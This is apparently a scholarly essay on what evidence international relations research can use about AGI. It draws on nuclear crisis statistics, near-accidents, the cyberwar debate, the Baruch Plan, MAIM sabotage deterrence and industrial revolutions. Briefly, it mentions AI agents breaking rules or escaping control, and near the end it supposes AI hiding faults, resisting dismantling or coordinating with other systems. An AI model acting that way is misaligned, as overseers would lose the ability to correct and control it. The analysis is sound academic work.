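In January 2013 International Organization published two statistical articles on whether nuclear weapons help a state get its way. In one, *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) examined 210 compellent threats from 1918 to 2001, in which one state demanded that another give something up or change its behavior. They found that nuclear states succeeded about as often as other states. They argued that a threat works best if the threatening state can seize what it wants or punish its opponent without serious consequences for itself, and that nuclear weapons seldom help with either.

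Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, examined 52 observations from 20 crises between nuclear states and found that the state with more nuclear weapons was more likely to win. He argued that such a state would suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can run a greater risk of one. His finding counts against Brodie's claim that extra bombs bring little advantage.

The two sides then criticized each other's data on Duck of Minerva. Kroenig objected that Sechser and Fuhrmann had used a new dataset that other scholars had not yet checked, while his own came from a well-established collection of crises. In *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, Sechser and Fuhrmann answered that the stronger and weaker sides in Kroenig's 20 crises had won at similar rates. Kroenig's result therefore seems to depend on how he divided the crises into pairs of states and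 which other factors he controlled for.

In *Survivability Not Superiority*, Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev reanalyzed Kroenig's data and found that winning was more closely related to having weapons that could survive an attack than to having more weapons. But they warned against drawing strong conclusions from any analysis of these data, because the sample was small and the results depended on the model. King and Zeng found the same model dependence in the data on UN peacekeeping, which had more than twice as many observations.

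The two articles may not contradict each other. CNAS's *How worried should U.S. policymakers be about nuclear blackmail?* (2014) points out that nuclear threats could be generally useless because opponents seldom believe them, while superiority still matters in the few crises between nuclear states. Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald argued in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) that these crises work in different ways, so the results depend on which cases researchers include and how they code them.

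More research has not settled the matter. Both sides wrote books, and a 2018 post on the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk noted that Kroenig had studied many of the same cases as Sechser and Fuhrmann but reached a different conclusion. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, concluded that both camps had overstated their claims, mainly because most studies neglect how states select themselves into crises. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) used declassified documents to argue that leaders in past crises had found superiority irrelevant at best, and at worst a source of dangerous pressure.

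### Gavin's objection

The historian Francis Gavin (2014) thought statistics were the wrong tool. In *What We Do, and Why it Matters*, he complained that neither article could explain the standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1958 to 1962, the most dangerous nuclear confrontation in history. He took little comfort from results about crises over Haiti or El Salvador, where it wasn't clear that nuclear weapons had played any part. He wrote that the average effect matters when studying smoking and cancer, but that he was more worried about the outliers among nuclear crises.

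Gavin also asked what a single observation in a dataset contains. President Kennedy had almost two weeks to decide what to do about the missiles in Cuba, and settled on a policy that few of his advisers would have proposed at the start. If he had been forced to decide on 16 October 1962, the outcome might have been very different, even with the same numbers of weapons. A dataset with one row for the crisis leaves out what both sides learned during it. Gavin also shared Achen and Snidal's worry about the crises that never began.

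Gavin (2021), in *A History of Things That Didn't Happen*, described the history of nuclear weapons as largely a history of events that did not occur. For him, the most important question was why nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. He thought political scientists rarely studied it because the outcome never varies, so there is nothing for a regression to explain.

Fuhrmann, Kroenig and Sechser (2014) jointly defended their use of statistics in *The Case for Using Statistics to Study Nuclear Security*, although Kroenig disagreed with the other two about the results. According to Gavin, they called qualitative methods "particularly ill equipped for assessing causality". Gavin replied by quoting passages from their earlier work in which each had used case studies to show how a cause operated.

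In a separate reply for a general audience, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2014) argued that nobody can tell which crises are outliers without first knowing the trend. They also doubted that archives could reveal everything, because leaders may find the nuclear danger so obvious that they never mention it. A statistical comparison could still show whether leaders behave differently when that danger is present. They accepted that statistics cannot answer some questions, and were already writing a book with more than a dozen case studies.

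Their points about archives and trends are good. But neither dataset contains a nuclear war, so neither could show what causes or prevents one. The articles are about bargaining under the threat of nuclear war, which has happened often enough to count. Editors of a leading journal accepted both because this bargaining was countable and closely related to the war everyone was worried about.

### Accidents that almost happened

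In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan asked how likely an accidental nuclear war was. Because none had occurred, he used near-accidents to compare two theories of how organizations handle dangerous technology.

High reliability theorists had studied places such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centers. They thought an organization could run a dangerous system safely if it put safety first, had backups for important parts and learned from its mistakes. The sociologist Charles Perrow disagreed. In his normal accidents theory, small faults in a complicated and tightly connected system will sooner or later combine in a way nobody foresaw. Extra safety devices may make this worse by adding parts that can interact.

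Both theories were compatible with the absence of accidental nuclear war, since Perrow expected such accidents to be rare. But they predicted different patterns in the smaller failures. If the reliability theorists were right, planned safeguards should have caught most errors early, and the organizations should have learned from them. If Perrow was right, there should have been strange combinations of faults, backups that caused trouble, and officials who hid their mistakes. Sagan chose American nuclear forces partly because their good safety record made them a hard test for Perrow's theory.

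He found many problems. One night during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring fault set off the wrong alarm, which was the signal for pilots to take off in interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway.

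In another case, a backup could have caused a false warning of war. The US Air Force kept a bomber carrying nuclear bombs circling near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that the crew could report whether a loss of contact with the radar meant an attack or a technical fault. In January 1968 one of these planes crashed on the ice a few miles from the base, and none of its bombs produced a nuclear explosion. If the plane had hit the base and a bomb had exploded, commanders would have lost contact with both the radar and the plane while their sensors detected a nuclear blast, much as they would have in a Soviet attack.

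Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better. Every one of these incidents ended safely, which a reliability theorist could cite in reply. But an officer who reaches the runway in time is much weaker evidence of a safe system than a safeguard that worked as designed.

Benoît Pelopidas argued in a 2017 article in the European Journal of International Security that scholars have paid too little attention to luck and tend to assume, when a crisis ends without disaster, that leaders had it under control. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Accounts differ on how close the crew came to firing it, but by some, the captain wanted to prepare the torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped talk him out of it. The Stimson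 Center's review likewise found that in at least one crisis, whether anyone used a nuclear weapon depended on one person's judgment, beyond the control of any head of state.

A dataset that records only who won a crisis does not distinguish a lucky escape from a well-managed success. Official files can also miss luck because they mostly record what governments decided and knew, and Kennedy did not know about the torpedo. But luck is hard to demonstrate, because a historian has to argue that the outcome could easily have been different, which is again a claim about something that didn't happen. Near-accidents make that argument more credible because they show where the safeguards failed.

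### Will cyberwar take place?

The cyberwar debate is a closer precedent for an author submitting to a journal today, because most of it took place in peer-reviewed journals. In "Cyber War Will Not Take Place", published in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* in 2012, Thomas Rid took his definition of war from the Prussian strategist Carl von Clausewitz. Under that definition, an act of war has to be violent or potentially violent, be a means to an end, and have a political end. Rid went through the best-known cyberattacks, including those on Estonia in 2007, and found none that met all three conditions. He classed them as sabotage, espionage or subversion.

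Rid's case was strong on the evidence of the time, but it depended partly on how he defined war. An attack that cost billions and killed nobody would not count as war, so no amount of that kind of damage could prove him wrong.

In "The Myth of Cyberwar", which International Security published in 2013, Erik Gartzke relied less on definitions and asked what a government could gain from a cyberattack. Engineers can repair most of the damage, so an attacker would usually need soldiers ready to take advantage while the target's systems were down. Cyberattacks would therefore mostly help states that were already strong. They also make poor threats, because a government can parade a missile without making it less useful, but if it reveals how it plans to break into a network, the target can fix the weakness.

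Lucas Kello took the opposite side in the same issue. He argued that IR scholars were neglecting a new danger because it didn't fit their idea of war. Cyberattacks could do serious economic and political harm without killing anyone or seizing territory, and private groups as well as states could carry them out. He thought scholars should develop theories of cyberattacks now instead of waiting for a disaster. Neither Kello nor Gartzke had a cyberwar to cite, but both could discuss Stuxnet, a computer worm that had damaged about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. Jon Lindsay, who later put the chance of AGI at about zero, published a case study of Stuxnet in Security Studies that year. He concluded that the worm had taken great resources to build and had only limited effects on Iran's program.

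In a 2014 article in the *Journal of Peace Research*, Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness listed about 110 cyber incidents between rival states from 2001 to 2011. Only 20 of 126 pairs of active rivals had used cyberattacks against each other, and most of the incidents did little damage. They concluded that states were holding back. They could include only incidents that had become public, so they may have missed some of the best-hidden operations, though an attack big enough to start a war would have been hard to hide.

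Later events mostly support the skeptics on war. Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 with a cyberattack on a satellite network that Ukraine's military used, but it did most of its damage with missiles and artillery. This fits Gartzke's view that cyberattacks mainly add to ordinary force.

Kello was right about the wider harm. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a program that spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world and, by an American government estimate, did about $10 billion of damage. No government treated it as an act of war. In 2025 a London hospital trust said that a criminal ransomware attack the year before had contributed to a patient's death. Kello's article was a fairly good guide to the next decade, but a reviewer in 2013 could have rejected it because there had been no cyberwar.

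### What AI had by late 2026

Scholars of nuclear war and cyberwar had no example of the event itself, but they had a good deal of evidence close to it.

| | Nuclear war, early 1960s | Cyberwar, 2014 | AGI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Bombs used twice in war and tested many times | Malware that had broken machinery | Very capable AI, but no system that clearly meets the strictest definitions |
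| Crises between states | Berlin, Quemoy, Cuba | Attacks on Estonia and Georgia | Disputes over chips, but no known military crisis over AGI |
| Declared policies | The American threat of "massive retaliation" | An American warning that it might answer a cyberattack with force | Rules on chips and military AI, but little on how a state would respond to a rival's AGI |
| Incidents | False alarms and bomber crashes | About 110 between rivals | AI agents that broke rules or briefly escaped control |

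The first row is probably the most important. Hiroshima had already shown what an atomic bomb could do, so Brodie could concentrate on how states would behave. An author writing about AGI has to deduce both the technology's effects and how states would react, and a mistake about the effects can ruin the analysis of the reactions. Brodie and Schelling are also a weaker precedent for journal publication than they seem, because they wrote much of their most influential work in books and for RAND.

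The lack of crises over AGI matters most for the invented manuscript. Schelling's argument about surprise attack became easier to examine once governments had faced each other over Berlin and Cuba, because historians could then study what each side had feared. American chip controls show that a government will accept some costs to slow a rival's AI, but they don't show that it would go to war to do so. Governments have also said little about AGI that a researcher could treat as a commitment. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but that agreement concerns existing weapons rather than AGI.

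AI offers more incidents to study. An author could follow Sagan and choose two theories of how AI developers lose control of their systems, then work out what each implies about the small failures that have already happened. But Sagan could read declassified military records, some of them released decades after the event. AI companies own most of the equivalent records and decide which to publish, so an author who wants to know whether a safeguard or luck ended an incident may have to rely on the company's account.

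## Does the history of nuclear weapons count as evidence about AI?

An author can borrow Sagan's method without assuming that AI is like a nuclear weapon. Many writers on AI go further and treat nuclear history as evidence of what will happen with AI. They argue, for example, that rival states will reject international control of AI, because the Soviet Union rejected it for atomic energy in 1946. A reviewer who has complained about missing historical cases then has to decide whether nuclear history counts as one.

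### What an analogy has to show

Someone who argues from analogy sees that two things are alike in some ways and infers that a further feature of the first also belongs to the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from the philosopher Thomas Reid. In 1785 Reid observed that other planets orbit the sun and turn on their axes as the Earth does, and that several have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" that they had living creatures too. Reid was right about the similarities but had no evidence that they had much to do with life.

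The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed stricter conditions in 1966. The two things must share observable properties, and those properties must be causally connected with the feature the author infers. The argument also fails if researchers already know that the second thing lacks something essential to how the first one works. Paul Bartha later proposed a version that also covers analogies that don't involve causes, such as those in mathematics. He asks authors to explain what connects the similarities with the conclusion in the familiar case, and to give a reason to think the same connection could hold in the new one. A single critical difference can defeat the argument, no matter how many similarities there are.

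Extra similarities can weaken an analogy. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which makes life on Mars a little more plausible. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so it resembled Antarctica less than it does today. But ancient Mars was more likely to have supported life, because freezing temperatures make life harder. AI and nuclear weapons are both powerful, useful in peace and war, and a source of rivalry between great powers. These similarities support a conclusion about AI only if the author explains what they lead to.

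An author who cites American restraint during the nuclear monopoly as a sign that the first state with AGI won't attack its rivals needs to know why the Americans held back. One possible reason is that they had too few bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) puts the number at fewer than 20 in 1947. If that was the reason, the case is weak evidence about AGI, because an AGI's owner could probably copy it many times. If American leaders thought a surprise attack was wrong, or feared a long war in Europe, the same reasons might restrain the owner of an AGI.

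Even a good analogy may show only that a claim deserves investigation. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory. Pointed metal attracted laboratory electricity, so he thought it might also attract lightning, and he wrote, "Let the experiment be made." French experimenters did it in 1752, and their result was much better evidence than his list, but nobody can yet run an equivalent experiment for AGI.

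A related problem arises if evidence is something that changes a probability. Scholars already know how the talks of 1946 ended, so comparing them to talks about AI doesn't give anyone a new observation. The comparison can affect the prior, but it doesn't test the claim. A historian who found new documents on why Stalin refused would add evidence.

### Analogies in the Vietnam decisions

IR scholars have their own reasons to distrust analogies. In *Analogies at War* (1992), Yuen Foong Khong studied how American officials used history when they decided in 1965 to send large ground forces to Vietnam. They cited Munich, the Korean War, and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, and Khong found that Korea influenced them most. The Korean War led them to think that the United States could save South Vietnam, but also that China might join the war if the Americans went too far, as it had in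 1950. This helps explain why President Johnson chose gradual escalation over harsher options.

Khong also found that officials tended to choose analogies for their surface resemblance and to keep them even after colleagues had pointed out important differences. In October 1964 George Ball, a senior State Department official, wrote a long memo explaining how South Vietnam differed from South Korea, but it did not persuade his colleagues. He explained that South Korea had a fairly stable government and faced an open invasion, while South Vietnam had a series of weak governments and faced mainly an insurgency.

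Richard Neustadt and Ernest May had already suggested a remedy in *Thinking in Time* (1986). They advised officials to separate what is known about a situation from what is unclear and what is presumed. Officials should then write down the similarities and differences between the situation and any past event that comes to mind. One of their examples was the swine flu scare of 1976, when American officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people, but the pandemic never came.

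An author can use this method in an afternoon, and reviewers would probably welcome the two lists. But the lists don't show which similarities matter, so the author still needs the kind of explanation that Hesse and Bartha ask for.

Khong's work also suggests a different paper, about how the nuclear analogy influences officials. If officials think of AGI as the next atomic bomb, they may act as if they were in a race to build it, even if the comparison is poor. In 2024 a US government commission called for a program modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. A scholar could trace how the analogy reached the commission and whether it changed the recommendation. The findings would be direct evidence for an anticipation claim, and the scholar would not have to defend the analogy.

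### What 43 works do with the analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear past. Hatz searched two large academic databases, a preprint server and the web for works in English, then checked the reference lists of the works selected. Each work had to be mainly about the risks or governance of AI and draw explicitly on nuclear history, technology or strategy. Hatz excluded works that engaged too little with a nuclear case or theory, and those that made no recommendations about AI.

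The second exclusion may have left out scholars who studied nuclear history closely and concluded that it offers no guidance on AI, since they might well have made no recommendation. The review is therefore a better guide to how people use the analogy than to whether it works.

Hatz sorted the works into four problem areas. Some look at the first years of nuclear technology, when scientists and officials were unsure what it would do. Others are about security strategy, including arms races and deterrence. A third group considers international institutions, often the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Most of the works on an "IAEA for AI" stress that software is harder to monitor than uranium, that private companies lead AI development, and that governments don't agree on the danger as they did after Hiroshima. The last group, on safety rules within a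 country, is the most hopeful. It includes the suggestion that AI developers, like nuclear operators, should have to show in advance that certain risks stay below a set level.

Critics of the analogy usually list differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Hatz replies that many authors use the analogy in ways that don't require a close likeness. They borrow concepts such as deterrence and stability, and they draw warnings about what failed, or about what worked for nuclear weapons but would not work for AI. They also use it to widen the range of policies people will discuss, because governments once seriously considered some very radical ones.

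A reviewer would probably accept concepts from the history of nuclear weapons only as a source of hypotheses. An author can use the concept of "mutual vulnerability" to decide what to look for, but not as evidence that two states with advanced AI would be mutually vulnerable.

The warnings and the radical policies are slightly more useful as evidence, because a single case can refute a claim that something always or never happens. The events of 1946 are a counterexample to the claim that governments will accept international control once they have seen a technology destroy a city. The American debate that year counts against the claim that no government would even consider giving up a decisive lead. Neither case shows how often such things happen.

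In a 2024 article in the European Journal of International Relations, Jeffrey Ding used nuclear history in a way that is easier to defend. As Hatz describes it, Ding studied when the United States did and did not help the Soviet Union, Russia and China make their nuclear weapons and materials safer. He found that sharing the more complex technologies took close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, and he then drew lessons for sharing AI safety techniques between rivals. A reviewer who doubted those lessons could still accept the article, because the cases test a claim about nuclear safety. This reasoning doesn't apply to the hypothetical manuscript as long as its main claim is about AGI.

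The table applies Hesse's and Bartha's conditions to three inferences that go beyond concepts and warnings.

| Inference about AI | Feature it needs | Does AI have it? | Difference that might defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals will reject international control | Inspections that reassure one side expose the other | Probably | In 1946 only one side had the technology |
| Key ideas will leak to rivals | A few people can carry out knowledge that rivals are able to use | Yes | Rivals also need huge numbers of chips |
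| The threat of sabotage will deter a dash for superintelligence | Each side can see the dash and stop it | Doubtful | Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack |

### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a State Department committee proposed that a new United Nations authority should own all the world's uranium and do all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would hand over its bombs and plants in stages. The financier Bernard Baruch, who represented the United States in the talks, presented a tougher version in June. Under the Baruch Plan, no country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the first step would be a survey of Soviet resources. The Soviet Union proposed instead that all atomic bombs be destroyed within three months of a treaty taking effect. In December ten countries voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice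 ended it.

Zaidi and Dafoe think several causes were each almost enough to make the talks fail. From August 1945 Stalin was fully committed to building his own bomb. Many American officials valued their monopoly and expected it to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. The plan also favored the United States, which could have learned the results of the Soviet survey and then withdrawn before giving up anything important.

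The cause that matters most for AI is a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have revealed Soviet factories and defenses in detail, which Moscow would have seen as a threat to its survival. AI probably has the same trade-off, because inspectors who could confirm that a company wasn't training a forbidden system might also learn how it trains its permitted ones.

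Zaidi and Dafoe think nuclear activity is easier to verify than AI, partly because nuclear tests are hard to hide. This difference strengthens the pessimistic conclusion, since the talks failed even with the easier technology. But Baker, whose work is included in Hatz's review, argues that inspectors could concentrate on AI chips, which they can count. That might make the problem no harder than those arms control has already solved.

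A second difference weakens the pessimistic conclusion. In 1946 only one side had the bomb, so every stage of disarmament favored one side or the other. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that the two countries might have found a fair bargain more easily if their forces had been equal. If two states were about equally advanced in AI, the failure of 1946 would be weaker evidence of what they would do.

The number of causes makes the case harder to use as evidence. If Stalin would have refused any plan, the talks would have failed even without the trade-off, so their failure doesn't show what effect the trade-off has. An author can fairly conclude from the case that agreement on controlling AI would be difficult, but not that it would be impossible.

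### Secrets and spies

Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, rejects some people's hope that the leading AI project could leave much of its safety work until just before it builds a very powerful system, and then use its lead to do that work. As Hatz reports the argument, Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security, and AI projects with equally good security would leak key ideas at a similar rate. Rivals would then stay close behind, leaving the leader little time for safety work.

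Suppose a project is twelve months ahead and plans to spend nine of them on safety. If leaks cut its lead to four months, it will have to drop more than half of that work or let a rival overtake it.

The inference requires knowledge that a few people can take out of a project and that a rival can use. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, passed details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. The US government also gave some help when it published an official account of the project in August 1945, which the Soviet secret police translated and printed in 30,000 copies. Groves had supported publication, partly to justify the project's cost.

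AI has this feature to a greater degree than the bomb did. Fuchs could pass on only a design, not a bomb. Someone who stole an AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would have the finished product, though they would still need chips to run it and many more to train a successor.

The history of nuclear weapons is better evidence that secrets leak than that rivals who obtain them catch up quickly. Even with help from spies, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States did, and a four-year lead would be very long in AI. In September 1944, two American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had estimated that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union might have taken longer without espionage, but historians disagree about how much longer.

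An author should also look for secrets that were kept. Britain hid its reading of German codes from Germany throughout the war and from the public until the 1970s, although thousands of people worked on it. One of them, John Cairncross, was a Soviet spy, which lends some support to Ord. Any such list will underrepresent well-kept secrets, because the best-kept ones never reach historians.

### Deterrence by sabotage

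Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely on nuclear strategy more heavily. They propose an AI counterpart to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that built superintelligence first might dominate everyone else, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. Its rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, with cyberattacks or, if necessary, strikes on data centers. If every government expected this, none would gain much by racing to build superintelligence.

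Under mutual assured destruction, a state can punish a nuclear attack after it happens. It can hardly miss the attack, and it doesn't have to know how far the enemy's research has got. Under MAIM, a state has to notice a rival's bid for AI dominance in time, decide that it has gone too far, and stop it.

Critics have focused on these steps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's essay *Refining MAIM* objects that the red lines are unclear and hard to monitor, and that sabotage might not stop a determined project. It adds that high stakes and great uncertainty would make governments' calculations unstable. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal assumes. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* is also skeptical.

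Nuclear history supports the critics' argument that states have trouble observing a rival's progress. The first Soviet bomb test, in August 1949, surprised most American intelligence and military planners, even though a bomb program is much easier to spot than AI research.

The closest precedents for MAIM are attacks on nuclear programs, and they are discouraging. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in International Security in 2011 that Israel's 1981 bombing of the Iraqi reactor led Saddam Hussein to start a secret and more determined weapons program. Stuxnet had only limited effects on Iran's nuclear program. These cases support the proposal by showing that states sometimes sabotage a rival's program. But the proposal also needs the threat of sabotage to make governments hold back, and Iraq and Iran continued their programs after the attacks.

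In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja begin their reply to critics with the expectation that capable states will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone designs a system around it. They think the right measures could turn this impulse into stable deterrence. The expectation about sabotage is plausible, and researchers can already look for evidence of it in what governments say and prepare for. It is less plausible if Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still protect a country from a rival with AGI, since that country would have less reason to strike early.

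MAIM depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, take nearly the opposite lesson from the Cold War. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare for attacks by rivals that use AI, so that it can ride out the transition to AGI without having to win a race.

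Both proposals have a basis in nuclear strategy, because Cold War stability depended on both vulnerable cities and well-protected weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues in effect treat data centers like the cities, and Frelinger and Mueller treat them more like missile submarines. Nuclear history can't settle which comparison is right, because that depends on what data centers will be used for. Scholars still disagree about whether having more bombs helped states in past crises, so an author shouldn't treat the lessons of nuclear deterrence as settled, even for nuclear weapons.

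### One history, but how many cases?

Zaidi and Dafoe admit that the talks of 1944 to 1951 are roughly one observation ("n=1"). One large shock could have changed the outcome. They mention a historian's speculation that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in the fall of 1945. They also had much better sources on the American side than on the Soviet side. Ord likewise notes that we can't directly see what would have happened otherwise.

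Zaidi and Dafoe therefore advise researchers to rely less on the outcome than on the many moments within the episode that show how officials formed beliefs and reacted to news. For example, the State Department's planners hoped that a technique called denaturing would make reactor fuel useless for bombs. Other scientists criticized the idea as soon as the plan became public, and it never worked as the planners had hoped. An author could hypothesize from this that officials who want an agreement will trust an unproven technical fix too much, and then look for the same behavior in current talks about AI.

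The number of relevant cases in nuclear history depends on the claim. The United States from 1945 to 1949 is the only case of a state that alone had a decisive weapon. There are many more cases for studying whether secrets leak, because ten countries have built nuclear weapons. Pakistan's program, for instance, used centrifuge designs that A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands in the 1970s. The ten programs are not independent, since nearly all of the later ones learned from earlier ones, but they support a general claim better than the Manhattan Project alone.

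An author can also use cases other than nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that the next best comparison for the Baruch Plan may be the earlier effort to put aviation under international control. Governments have also negotiated over chemical and biological weapons. If control failed in several of these cases because of the same feature, and AI shares it, the argument would no longer depend on Stalin.

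### A submission from 1939

An author who tells reviewers that their standards would have ruled out the atomic bomb will probably cite Leo Szilard, whose story Hendrycks and colleagues retell. In a speech in September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read a report of the speech and soon thought of a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose that in the spring of 1939 he had sent a journal like International Security a paper predicting that one bomb would soon be able to destroy a city.

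He had no historical case, since no bomb had come close to doing this, so his evidence came from physics. German chemists had recently split uranium atoms with neutrons. In March 1939, in an experiment at Columbia University, Szilard and Walter Zinn found that each splitting atom released about two neutrons, which might split more atoms. If each split leads on average to k more, a reaction that starts with one atom will split kⁿ atoms in the nth generation.

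With k at 0.9, the reaction has almost died out after 80 generations. With k at 2, the eightieth generation contains about 1.2 × 10²⁴ splits, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium, and the whole process takes less than a millionth of a second. The argument therefore depended largely on whether k could be greater than 1. Szilard's experiment showed that k might be high enough, but didn't prove it, because many neutrons escape or get absorbed.

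A careful reviewer could still have objected that nobody knew how much uranium a bomb would need. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, which Szilard had helped to draft, suggesting that such a bomb might be too heavy for an airplane and have to arrive by ship. In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, calculated that about a pound of the right kind of uranium might be enough. Their figure was far too low, but they were right that an airplane could carry the bomb.

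The reviewer could also have pointed to a poor record of similar predictions. In the 1880s some French naval thinkers expected cheap torpedo boats to make battleships useless. In 1924 newspapers reported on an inventor's "death ray". In 1939 many people expected bombers to decide the next war within weeks. British officials had prepared for about 600,000 deaths in the first two months, but German attacks killed about 60,000 British civilians in the entire war. People remember Szilard better than the death ray because he was right.

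Both sides of this dispute have a point, and simple arithmetic can combine them. Suppose that one in 20 predictions of a decisive weapon comes true. Suppose also that nine in ten true predictions have experimental support as good as Szilard's, compared with one in ten false ones. The chance that a prediction with such support is true is then:

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32 percent.

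The numbers are invented, but they show why a reviewer could reasonably start out very doubtful and still take the paper seriously. A one-in-three chance of a bomb that could destroy a city would have been ample reason to publish the paper.

An author writing about AGI has some advantages over Szilard, because AI systems already do a great deal of skilled work, while nobody achieved a nuclear chain reaction until December 1942. But AGI has no well-understood theory behind it and no single agreed quantity that decides the question. The closest equivalent to k may be whether each improvement in AI that does AI research leads to further improvements at least as large. Researchers can try to estimate this, but it is much harder to measure than the number of neutrons from a uranium atom.

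Szilard's physics also supported only the claim that a bomb could be built. He and Einstein worried that Germany would build one first. The fear was reasonable, but in 1942 German officials decided against a large effort, so the United States was racing a rival that had largely dropped out. Similarly, good evidence that engineers can build AGI would not show that the rival in the hypothetical manuscript is close to building it.

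Szilard asked other physicists to keep their results secret and warned the government without waiting for a journal. According to Katja Grace's 2015 study, which Hatz summarizes, his efforts had limited or ambiguous success. An author who thinks the danger is urgent might also write to officials, but that doesn't make the evidence any stronger.

### What a bomb can't do

Nuclear history is least useful for claims about loss of control over AI. Zaidi and Dafoe note that nuclear bombs and power plants, unlike AI, "are not complex adaptive (intelligent) systems", so their accident risks are probably easier to manage. A bomb can't hide a fault from an inspector or resist being dismantled.

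Some Manhattan Project physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a reaction in the air and burn up the atmosphere, a disaster nobody could have stopped. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later said he would have wanted to stop if the chance had been greater than about three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss this threshold in connection with AI. It is a useful standard for how much risk to accept, but the physicists could check their fear with calculations because nitrogen follows the same laws whether or not anyone is testing it, and nobody can do a similar calculation for a superintelligence.

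Some nuclear accidents do support part of the argument about loss of control. In May 1946, Louis Slotin was holding two parts of a bomb core apart with a screwdriver at Los Alamos when it slipped. The reaction released a deadly dose of radiation before he could separate them, and he died nine days later. The accident is an example of a process that runs faster than people can react. But the reaction ended once he pushed the parts apart, and it did not restart itself.

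Deterrence has the same limit. The threat of sabotage might persuade a government not to build a dangerous system, but nuclear history contains no evidence on whether threats would restrain the system itself, because all of the adversaries in that history were people. Armies that overthrew the governments that paid for them are a better example of something turning against its creators. To use that comparison, an author would have to show that an AI system could have its own aims and work with other systems to pursue them, as officers do in a coup.

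## Do the industrial revolutions count as evidence about AI?

Nuclear weapons have few uses outside war, while people already use AI for many kinds of work. Some scholars therefore prefer to compare AI to steam power, electricity or computers. Economists call these general-purpose technologies, which spread through many industries and change them over decades.

The clearest example in IR is the work of Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. In 2024 he published an article on the subject in ISQ and a book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, which won the 2025 Lepgold Prize for the best book in IR. Ding wants to know how AI will affect the balance of power, but most of his evidence comes from earlier technologies, so reviewers could judge his work like any other historical argument.

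### Inventing first or adopting widely

Ding asks why some great powers overtake others during technological revolutions. The usual answer is leading-sector theory, which an IMF review of his book (2024) associates with historians such as Paul Kennedy. In this theory, a country pulls ahead by being the first to master a new industry, such as steel or semiconductors, and earning monopoly profits from it.

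Ding thinks it matters more which country gets a general-purpose technology into use across its whole economy. That takes many ordinary engineers, so he expects the winner to be good at training them.

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, explain why wide adoption is slow. Factory owners saved little energy by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory. The first industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but electricity did not fully affect manufacturing productivity until the 1920s.

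The two theories have different observable implications:

| | Leading sectors | Wide adoption |
|---|---|---|
| When the gains come | Soon after the breakthrough | Decades later |
| Where the winner is ahead | Invention | Use across the economy |
| Where productivity grows | A few new industries | Many industries |
| What training matters most | Training for top experts | Training for large numbers of engineers |

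Ding tested these theories against three industrial revolutions. In the first, from 1780 to 1840, France trained excellent engineers but did not spread their knowledge widely. Britain had apprenticeships and mechanics' institutes with night lectures, and it used machinery in many industries.

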